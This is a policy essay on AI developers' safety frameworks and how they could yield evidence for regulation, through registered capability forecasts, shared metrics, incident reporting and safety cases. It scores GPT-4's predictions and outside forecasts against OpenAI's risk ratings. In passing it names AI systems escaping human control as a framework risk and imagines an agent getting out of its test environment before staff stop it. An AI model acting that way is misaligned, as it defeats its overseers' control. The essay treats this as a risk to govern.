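# Designing AI developers' safety frameworks to produce evidence for regulation

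## Why voluntary safety frameworks were proposed as trials for regulation

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Frameworks usually cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023 as a voluntary measure. Several of the frameworks' designers defended them partly as trials in which companies would test rules on themselves and lawmakers could later adopt whatever had worked.

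How much lawmakers can learn this way depends on what the companies record and publish. Proposals to improve that record would have developers register forecasts of their models' capabilities in advance, use shared metrics, report incidents and near misses, and publish safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

### What a safety framework contains

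The template came from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR proposed that a developer should state five things: its limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue), the protections it needs, the evaluations that would give early warning, what it will do if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready, and how outsiders can check whether it is keeping its word.

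Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has a stated dangerous capability, stated protections will be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests setting this at a chance above about 10 percent for someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

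The hard part is finding out whether a model has reached the threshold. A decisive experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Karnofsky describes substitutes, from expensive to cheap. Participants can attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in. A human expert can play the part of a future model and advise one group by chat, to show where in the process advice matters most. The cheapest tests, and the most common when he wrote, are sets of questions about chemistry and biology. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a poor score is fair evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model has reached it.

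A poor score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard to get its best performance, since better prompts, further training or extra tools can bring out abilities that a first test missed. Developers therefore leave a margin. Under its first policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods). It aimed to set the tests' trigger about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the real threshold, so that a model just under the trigger at one check would be tested again before it reached the threshold.

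Once tests suggest that a model has reached the threshold, the "then" half of the commitment applies. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Each measure is weak without the other. For example, someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. To check the first measure, a red team (testers who act as attackers) tries to get past the refusals and the monitoring, and the developer accepts the protection only if the team fails. A developer that cannot manage both measures should not deploy or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

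In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably lacked this capability. But in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

### From Anthropic's policy to twelve frameworks

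Anthropic (2023) announced the first framework on 19 September 2023. It modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter safety and security at each level. Anthropic had not yet written the measures for the fourth level and admitted that they might depend on unsolved research problems. It called the commitments an early iteration, expected to correct course, and hoped that policymakers would find them useful. METR published its general proposal a week later and described voluntary policies as a "testbed" for future rules. In October, after readers worried that METR seemed to be offering company policies in place of law, it revised its page to state that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in prepared remarks at the UK AI Safety Summit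 that such policies were a "prototype" for regulation and no substitute for it.

OpenAI followed with a beta version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed a common set of promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists these promises and reactions to them. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, commits signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the developer xAI, said that the promises helped lay the foundation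 for domestic regulation.

Several companies published frameworks around the Paris deadline. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies with frameworks. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two are Magic and NVIDIA. The six signatories not listed are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

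### The case for prototyping rules

A trial is appealing because policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which takes the term from an earlier international report, adds that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly.

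Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy do not resolve this on their own. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that for catastrophic risks, the missing evidence would be a catastrophe, which is what policy is supposed to prevent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that industries used the same language to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels, and argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. An if-then commitment is one way to address this problem, because the burdensome restrictions apply only when a test gives a reason for them. Until then, a company has to make a plan and keep testing.

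Karnofsky argues that this conditional form lets people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive accept the same commitment. The first group expects it to bring protections quickly, and the second expects it to require little beyond the tests. But nobody yet knows how to put such a commitment into practice, including which tests to run, how much security is enough and who should check. Companies can try several answers at once, drop the impractical ones and revise the rest, which he thinks may be the fastest way to learn at this early stage. The answers that hold up can become the basis for rules that bind everyone. He adds that commitments can also help a company plan, since a developer that expects to reach a threshold in a given number of years can work out how many people it needs on security and safeguards by then.

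He also sketched a timeline. In the first one to two years, more companies, and perhaps governments and civil society groups, would publish if-then commitments, while companies that already had them would run the tests, build the protections and learn what was practical. After that, the emphasis would shift to formal industry standards, such as those from the International Organization for Standardization, and to outside audits. Once practices had matured enough for formal standards, possibly after about two years, policymakers could write regulations based on the commitments that had proved practical. METR's earlier account added that the trial would also produce staff who had run a framework inside a company, knew things a regulator needed to know, and could go to work for one.

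Legislation came before the middle stage of this sequence had produced much. California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, in September 2025 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026), roughly a year after Karnofsky wrote. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues still found no standardised outside audits of compliance.

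Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, because one should not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and because a given capability becomes cheaper over time and so reaches developers who have made no commitments. In the long run he wanted regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves, probably with international coordination. He warned that many current tests and protections could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and that if dangerous capabilities came quickly, the commitments might not be ready to contain them. Testing can never fully rule out that a model has a capability, and the commitments are poorly suited to risks that build up through many small incidents or that nobody has thought of. Careful companies might also keep their commitments while careless ones rush ahead, so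 he and METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if a competitor without such commitments came close to building something comparably dangerous. METR wanted any company that used the clause to say openly that its own work was no longer safe.

Aviation offers a precedent for basing regulation on voluntary safety practices. Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, observes that airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations before US regulators built formal rules on them. It also explains why AI may not develop the same way. Aviation had decades, and industries like it learn from accidents. For example, a dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. A severe enough AI failure might leave no opportunity to learn from it. This seems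 a serious objection to overly optimistic readings of the aviation story, and it means that the lessons from a trial of AI rules have to come from tests, forecasts and small failures.

[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above should read: "The objection is a serious one, and it means that a trial of AI rules has to yield its lessons from tests, forecasts and small failures."]

### Four conditions for an informative trial

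A safety framework can help the company that wrote it without teaching anyone else much. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky lists a "forcing function" first among the original goals, meaning that a company that has publicly tied its next model to certain protections will work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. This can work even if the company keeps all of its preparations private. But a legislator who wants to turn the weapons commitment into law needs to know more than what the twelve published promises say, including whether companies predicted the capability, whether their tests detected it, whether the protections held, and whether the companies' own judgement on these points can be trusted.

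For a safety framework to work as a trial, the developer has to state its claim before it has the result. A company that decides what counts as dangerous after seeing a model's scores can always conclude that the model is safe enough. Revising a framework is not a fault in itself, since prototypes are meant to be changed. But an outsider can hardly tell from the texts alone whether a threshold was changed because experience showed it was wrong or because it had become inconvenient. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. One of them is a 2026 rewrite that the company justified mainly by the conduct of other developers, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would help if developers registered forecasts in advance that others could score afterwards. For example, a developer might record in January a 30 percent chance that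 its next model will cross its biological-weapons threshold by December. Karnofsky's staffing plans already depend on forecasts of this kind, but a regulator cannot score a forecast that stays inside the company.

Companies also have to measure the same thing, but their thresholds currently differ even for a single risk. In the policies that METR compiled, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks about additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. If both companies report that a model is below the threshold, they have therefore not reported the same finding. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, adds that reasonable observers could disagree about what a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" covers, and proposes that standards bodies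 draw up a common list of the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Shared metrics conflict slightly with prototyping, which benefits from companies trying different methods. But every developer could run one identical laboratory exercise with novices, alongside its own tests, and report how much the model raised the novices' success rate.

A company has good commercial reasons to publicize the safeguards that worked and keep quiet about those that failed. If only the successes are published, a weak safeguard looks just like a strong one. Incident reporting addresses this problem. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, matter most where a full-scale accident would be too harmful to accept as a way of learning. For example, a developer might report that an AI agent got out of its test environment and that staff stopped it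 before it did any damage.

Someone outside the company still has to be able to check its reasoning. The verdict that a model is safe to release depends on how hard the testers pushed it, which tests they chose, how wide a margin they left and how well the safeguards held up, and the verdict alone doesn't show which of these is weakest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that there is no forum where developers must justify their safety decisions, and that they revise their commitments unilaterally. A published safety case would open the reasoning to challenge. For example, a developer could set out why its model will not enable a novice to build a weapon, with the test results behind each step, and a biologist could then dispute a particular step. Some of that evidence would be dangerous to publish. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold such material from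 the public while sharing more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, so government evaluators may be the only outsiders able to check the whole argument for biological risks.

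## Developers' own forecasts: GPT-4's registered predictions and what followed

While OpenAI was training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, its staff recorded how well they expected the finished model to perform. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes these predictions and how they compared with the results. GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, but the exercise shows in some detail what a developer can predict, and OpenAI later pledged to do more.

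### What OpenAI predicted

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4 and measured their loss on a body of internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training. The term aC^b shrinks as compute increases, so b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. OpenAI estimated the constants from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using partial results, and reported that the final loss matched it closely.

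Loss alone tells a policymaker very little about what a model can do. OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the logarithms over a set of problems P, and reversed the sign to get a positive number. This number fell with compute roughly as follows, where α and k are positive constants:

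−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

This example of the forecast uses invented numbers and, like OpenAI's charts, sets GPT-4's compute to 1. If the left-hand side is 4.0 for a model with C = 0.00001 and 2.0 for a model with C = 0.001, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the value, so 100^k = 2 and k is about 0.15. GPT-4 has 1,000 times the compute of the second model, so its forecast value is 2.0 divided by 1,000^k (about 2.83), or about 0.71. Raising e to the power of −0.71 converts this to a typical pass rate of about 49 percent (strictly, a geometric mean across the problems).

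The two small models in this example have typical pass rates of about 2 and 14 percent, so the forecast is for a model that programs much better than either. The forecast is also somewhat sensitive to measurement. It would rise to about 54 percent if the second model's value were 1.9 instead of 2.0, which is a good reason to register a range and not just a single number.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six buckets of difficulty, based on how smaller models had performed. It fitted the curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before training began. The published chart covers the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. Predictions for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket,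 where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI did not say how far off this forecast was or explain why. Overestimating performance on easy coding problems does little harm, but a developer that underestimated a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge could lack safeguards when it needed them.

The method also leaves out any ability that the small models lack entirely. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

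OpenAI made the predictions public only with the results. Outsiders therefore must trust that the predictions came first, and they cannot tell whether OpenAI registered others that failed. They also cannot repeat the calculation, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. This does not suggest that OpenAI misreported anything, but a regulator would want better evidence. A developer could easily solve the timing problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of its forecast, a short code computed from the text, before training and releasing the text afterwards. Anyone could then check that the text had not changed.

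### The pledge and OpenAI's later documents

OpenAI wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The plan was more ambitious than the GPT-4 predictions, which had covered loss and one coding test.

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave forecasting a formal role. Because protections such as stronger security take a long time to build, OpenAI committed to studying how dangerous capabilities grow with scale and to maintaining an internal "preparedness roadmap". A specialist team would send monthly reports to the company's leadership, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. A forecast could itself trigger action. In one hypothetical scenario, the team discovers a better prompting technique and now projects that a model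 will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, so OpenAI stops developing the model until it has adequate mitigations. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing any of these forecasts.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives forecasts a smaller role and no longer mentions the roadmap or the monthly reports. Forecasts help OpenAI decide whether to assess a model partway through development, and a forecast that a model will reach the highest level, Critical, calls for extra safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying a model, with redactions where necessary, but it does not promise to publish its forecasts.

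In the second version, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" before it runs the tests. These are the test scores at which a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Setting them in advance makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. However, the thresholds indicate what a score would mean, not what score OpenAI expects, and the final decision still rests on a broader judgement of the evidence.

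OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, also has preset test levels but no capability forecasts. It is the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires forecasts, so regulators may see some that the public does not. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, would be a poor place to register forecasts because they come out when a model launches. A prediction that first appeared in one would have the same timing problem as those for GPT-4.

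OpenAI has also made looser public predictions. The system card for its o3 reasoning model reported that o3 was below the High threshold in all three of the framework's risk categories. In biology, High means meaningful help for novices. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company expected upcoming models to reach that level. Axios reported the warning the same month in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected this of "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025). By 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 and a related model as High in biology, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card.

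The expectation was broadly right, but it is hard to give OpenAI much credit for it as a forecast. The statement had no date or probability, and "some of the successors" could have covered models released years later. OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A forecast that others can score would have to state whether such a precautionary rating counts.

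OpenAI gave a more specific warning on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests, and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model at the Critical level.

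The public therefore had 27 days' notice before the release, which was useful to anyone with software to defend. But the notice described a model that already existed, whereas in the 2023 scenario OpenAI's staff foresaw critical cyber risk six months ahead. They may have made such a forecast for Astra, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did or, if so, how accurate it was.

### Outside forecasters and a baseline rate of progress

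Google DeepMind instead used professional forecasters for its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Outside forecasters have less at stake in the answer than the company's own staff, but they usually lack the results from small training runs on which OpenAI based its curves. Public surveys of forecasters are even more independent, since the developer need not be involved.

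Anthropic has instead built a forecast into one of its capability thresholds, which concerns AI systems that automate research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach this threshold. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which Anthropic defines as double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Automation, and not just more staff or compute, must also plausibly explain much of the doubling.

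In the policy's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that 81-fold increase in one year.

The ninefold figure is only an example, and the policy does not state what rate Anthropic expects. The choice of baseline can decide whether progress counts as having doubled. If effective scale grew 40-fold in a year, progress would have more than doubled against a baseline of sixfold growth, since two normal years would give only 36-fold growth. Doubling a ninefold baseline would take 81-fold growth, so 40-fold would fall well short. If Anthropic chose the baseline only after seeing the year's progress, outsiders could not tell whether the threshold had moved. Publishing an expected rate at the start of each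 year would largely solve this.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One hard case was progress that is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. In July Anthropic decided that this would not count, because AI might just keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Recognising such a case requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

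OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for a similar threshold. Under the second version of its framework, one sign that a model has reached Critical in self-improvement is that it produces a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months. People can still disagree about which advances are equivalent, but OpenAI cannot later raise its expectations for 2024.

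### Why test scores are easier to forecast than dangerous abilities

Researchers can forecast test scores fairly well when they have a long series of earlier scores to extend. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 language models. They chose a method that uses a model's release date to estimate its Elo rating, which is based on people's comparisons of model answers, and then uses that rating to estimate its test score. In February 2025 they predicted that at the beginning of 2026, general-purpose agents that testers had made little effort to optimise would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software development, and the best agents would score 87 percent.

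These predictions gave numbers and a date, so anyone could check them. The 33-point gap between them comes from how people build and set up the agents, not from the date, so a registered forecast would need to specify this as well. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not accounted for recent gains from giving models more computing power when they answer.

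A forecast about biological weapons also requires inferring from the test score what a person could do with the model. Karnofsky noted that a high score on the question sets developers use is only weak evidence of that, and that a low score may only mean the testers did not try hard enough. So even after testing, it may be unclear whether a forecast about the underlying ability was right.

Developers hope to anticipate dangerous abilities by watching for precursors, easier abilities that should appear first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why this may fail. A precursor and a dangerous ability could appear together if some third factor causes both. The gap between them could also be smaller than the developer expects, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. Better algorithms and improvements after training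 can also add abilities without more training compute, so a testing schedule based on compute alone could miss them.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin from its first policy, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about how large the margin should be. It replaced the margin with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the models. That was probably more honest than keeping a number nobody could justify, but informal estimates are harder to check.

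There is some evidence that researchers can predict when a model will acquire a new ability if they understand how that ability develops inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, a simple ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. Before a model acquires induction, it forms a component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random starting points. The time at which this component formed predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, with a correlation of 0.977, and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

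Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in a public, time-stamped record and tested it on new models. The predicted interval contained the result for 10 out of 10 models in one test and 9 out of 10 in another, with no false alarms. But the rule failed when Howe built an artificial language in which the early component was useful for something else. In all 10 runs where the models could not acquire induction, the component formed anyway and set off a false alarm. Adding a second signal, early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms.

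These are good standards for registration, and stricter than OpenAI's in 2023, because outsiders can check the order of events and Howe reported the failed predictions as well as the successes. However, the method applies to small models and to named abilities with a known internal precursor. Helping a novice make a weapon draws on many abilities at once, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for it.

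### Sharing forecasts before training

Technical difficulty justifies wide error margins on a forecast, but it does not explain why developers keep their forecasts private. Their stated reasons for withholding information concern disclosure in general. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4, and its current framework allows redactions to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for the same purposes, and also for legal compliance and personal privacy.

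Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers how these concerns would apply to a forecast. Competitors could learn from it about a company's costs and the likely performance of its next model, and if the company also disclosed its training dates, they could change their own release plans. These commercial costs are real, but the safety argument seems weaker for a bare forecast, since a probability of crossing a threshold contains no instructions for building anything. OpenAI itself announced in June 2025 that more dangerous models were coming.

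Belfield proposes that before a major training run, companies tell the public or their home government what capability level they expect and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. They would also share the expected training dates and compute, and describe the training data. Governments could check these figures against one another and ask for an explanation if, for example, a company forecast a modest model but planned an enormous training run. After training, anyone with access to the forecast could compare it with the result. Belfield expects this to take little extra work, because companies that keep the Seoul commitments should already have such predictions. Companies could give information that is too sensitive to publish to governments alone, but the public would then have to trust governments to score the forecasts.

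In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes, more radically, that a government agency or an independent body do the forecasting instead of developers. It would run AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specified disasters over periods of one to twelve months. To protect trade secrets, only the probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators would leave the secure system. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in development. Abaluck argues that this could prompt action earlier than if-then commitments, which take effect only after a model has shown a dangerous capability.

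Abaluck's proposal requires much more precise questions than OpenAI has answered publicly. One example specifies that a model is released by a certain date without enhanced biological safeguards, that an incident kills at least a million people within the following year, and that the model plays a substantial causal role. Such events are too rare to show whether forecasters are any good, so Abaluck would test them on questions that resolve often, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. So far the best AI forecasters do about as well as the median member of the public who takes part in forecasting studies, and worse than people with a proven record. Even a good record on benchmark scores would leave some doubt about a forecaster's estimates of disasters, for much the same reason that GPT-4's coding forecast could not show whether the model would help someone build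 a weapon.

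## Outside forecasts scored against OpenAI's risk ratings

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, several hundred people outside OpenAI forecast how well AI models would score on standard tests and whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the models' dangers. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecasts had numbers and a deadline, unlike OpenAI's later public warnings about biology.

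The organisers recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter, and kept 421 respondents after filtering the data. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the organisers in January 2026 and found that 73 percent of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. One might expect such respondents to overestimate progress, which makes their underestimates more interesting.

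### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters answered five questions about the best score on a benchmark (a standard test) by the end of 2025, and four about the ratings in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework. The framework graded each category of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. One category, CBRN, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
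|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks, where 1 matches an expert's solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity rating rises to Medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
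| CBRN rating rises to High | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| Model autonomy rating rises to Medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Persuasion rating rises to High | Medium | 40% likely | Not scored |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents were about seven points too high, and Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87 percent for the best agents was about six points too high. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored about 24 percent, already above the median forecast of the people who had answered by then. Those who answered afterwards tended to guess too high, and the combined median fell between the two groups, close to the actual result.

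The forecast for Cybench was furthest off, by 20 points. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, which might suggest that their models were dangerous, so part of the error was in predicting what companies would publish. The organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting point. The survey listed the best score as 35 percent, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts*.

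In its system card for o1-preview, the reference model, OpenAI (2024) gave starting ratings of Medium for CBRN and persuasion, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Epoch AI reports the CBRN and cybersecurity ratings correctly, but Binksmith and colleagues swap them. The mistake does not affect the scoring, because each question specified the rating that OpenAI would have to report.

### Scoring the risk-rating forecasts

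A common way to score forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score. For each question, take the forecast probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Answering 50 percent to everything always gives 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 30 percent likely can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 by answering 30 percent, compared with 0.25 by answering 50 percent and 0.30 by answering 0 percent.

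All three of the rating changes that could be scored happened, so the median forecasts give:

- Cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- CBRN: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- Model autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225

The average is 0.7725 / 3, or about 0.258, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. The CBRN question accounts for most of the total.

Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. Even if 60, 30 and 65 percent had been exactly the right probabilities and the three events had been independent, these forecasts would have scored worse than 0.25 about 40 percent of the time. With probabilities like these, a perfect forecaster would need roughly 150 independent questions before their expected advantage over answering 50 percent every time reached twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. The real questions were also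 not independent, since one strong model could raise several ratings at once. And because every event happened, someone who answered 90 percent to everything would have scored an excellent 0.01 without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

To learn whose forecasts to trust, a regulator would therefore need many more questions, most of them about events whose outcomes are known soon. Ratings that change once or twice a year change too rarely to provide those questions.

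### How OpenAI's revision affected the questions

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which dropped persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. Nobody could score the 40 percent forecast after that, because OpenAI had stopped rating models on persuasion.

OpenAI explained that the framework now covered only risks of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, while other commentators welcomed the clearer risk categories. OpenAI gave a coherent reason, and there is no evidence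 that it was trying to avoid a bad rating. But whatever the motive, forecasts of future persuasion ratings could no longer be scored.

The revision nearly made two more questions impossible to score, because it also abolished the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. OpenAI had already rated its o3-mini model Medium for autonomy in January, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, reported the company's first Medium rating for cybersecurity. If those models had come out in May, OpenAI could not have rated them Medium.

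Scoring the CBRN question took a judgement call because OpenAI had redefined its High level. The old level covered help for novices with any CBRN weapon, or help for an expert in developing a new kind of threat. The new one covers help for novices with known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI moved new kinds of biological threat up to Critical, and nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues said they would therefore record the question as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's later analysis counted the answer as yes. That seems reasonable, since both versions cover help for novices, but it greatly affects the result. Without the CBRN question, the Brier score falls from 0.258 to 0.141, which is much better than always answering 50 percent.

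A forecast about a developer therefore needs a measure that the developer cannot withdraw. The organisers' Cybench question had one because it specified the 40 tasks as published in August 2024. A question about a risk rating could similarly quote the definition in force at the time of the forecast, and name an outside panel to apply that definition if the developer changes its framework.

Forecasting questions based on independent tests also need careful wording, and a good one would specify the version of the test and who runs it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score is hard to compare with the one respondents saw. On FrontierMath, OpenAI measured o3 at about 24 percent, but Epoch AI measured it at about 19 percent at most.

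OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in another form, listing "harmful manipulation" as a risk category in the framework it published in 2026 to meet legal requirements. However, it calls its approach exploratory and sets no levels for the category, so forecasters still have no rating to predict.

### Ratings as company decisions

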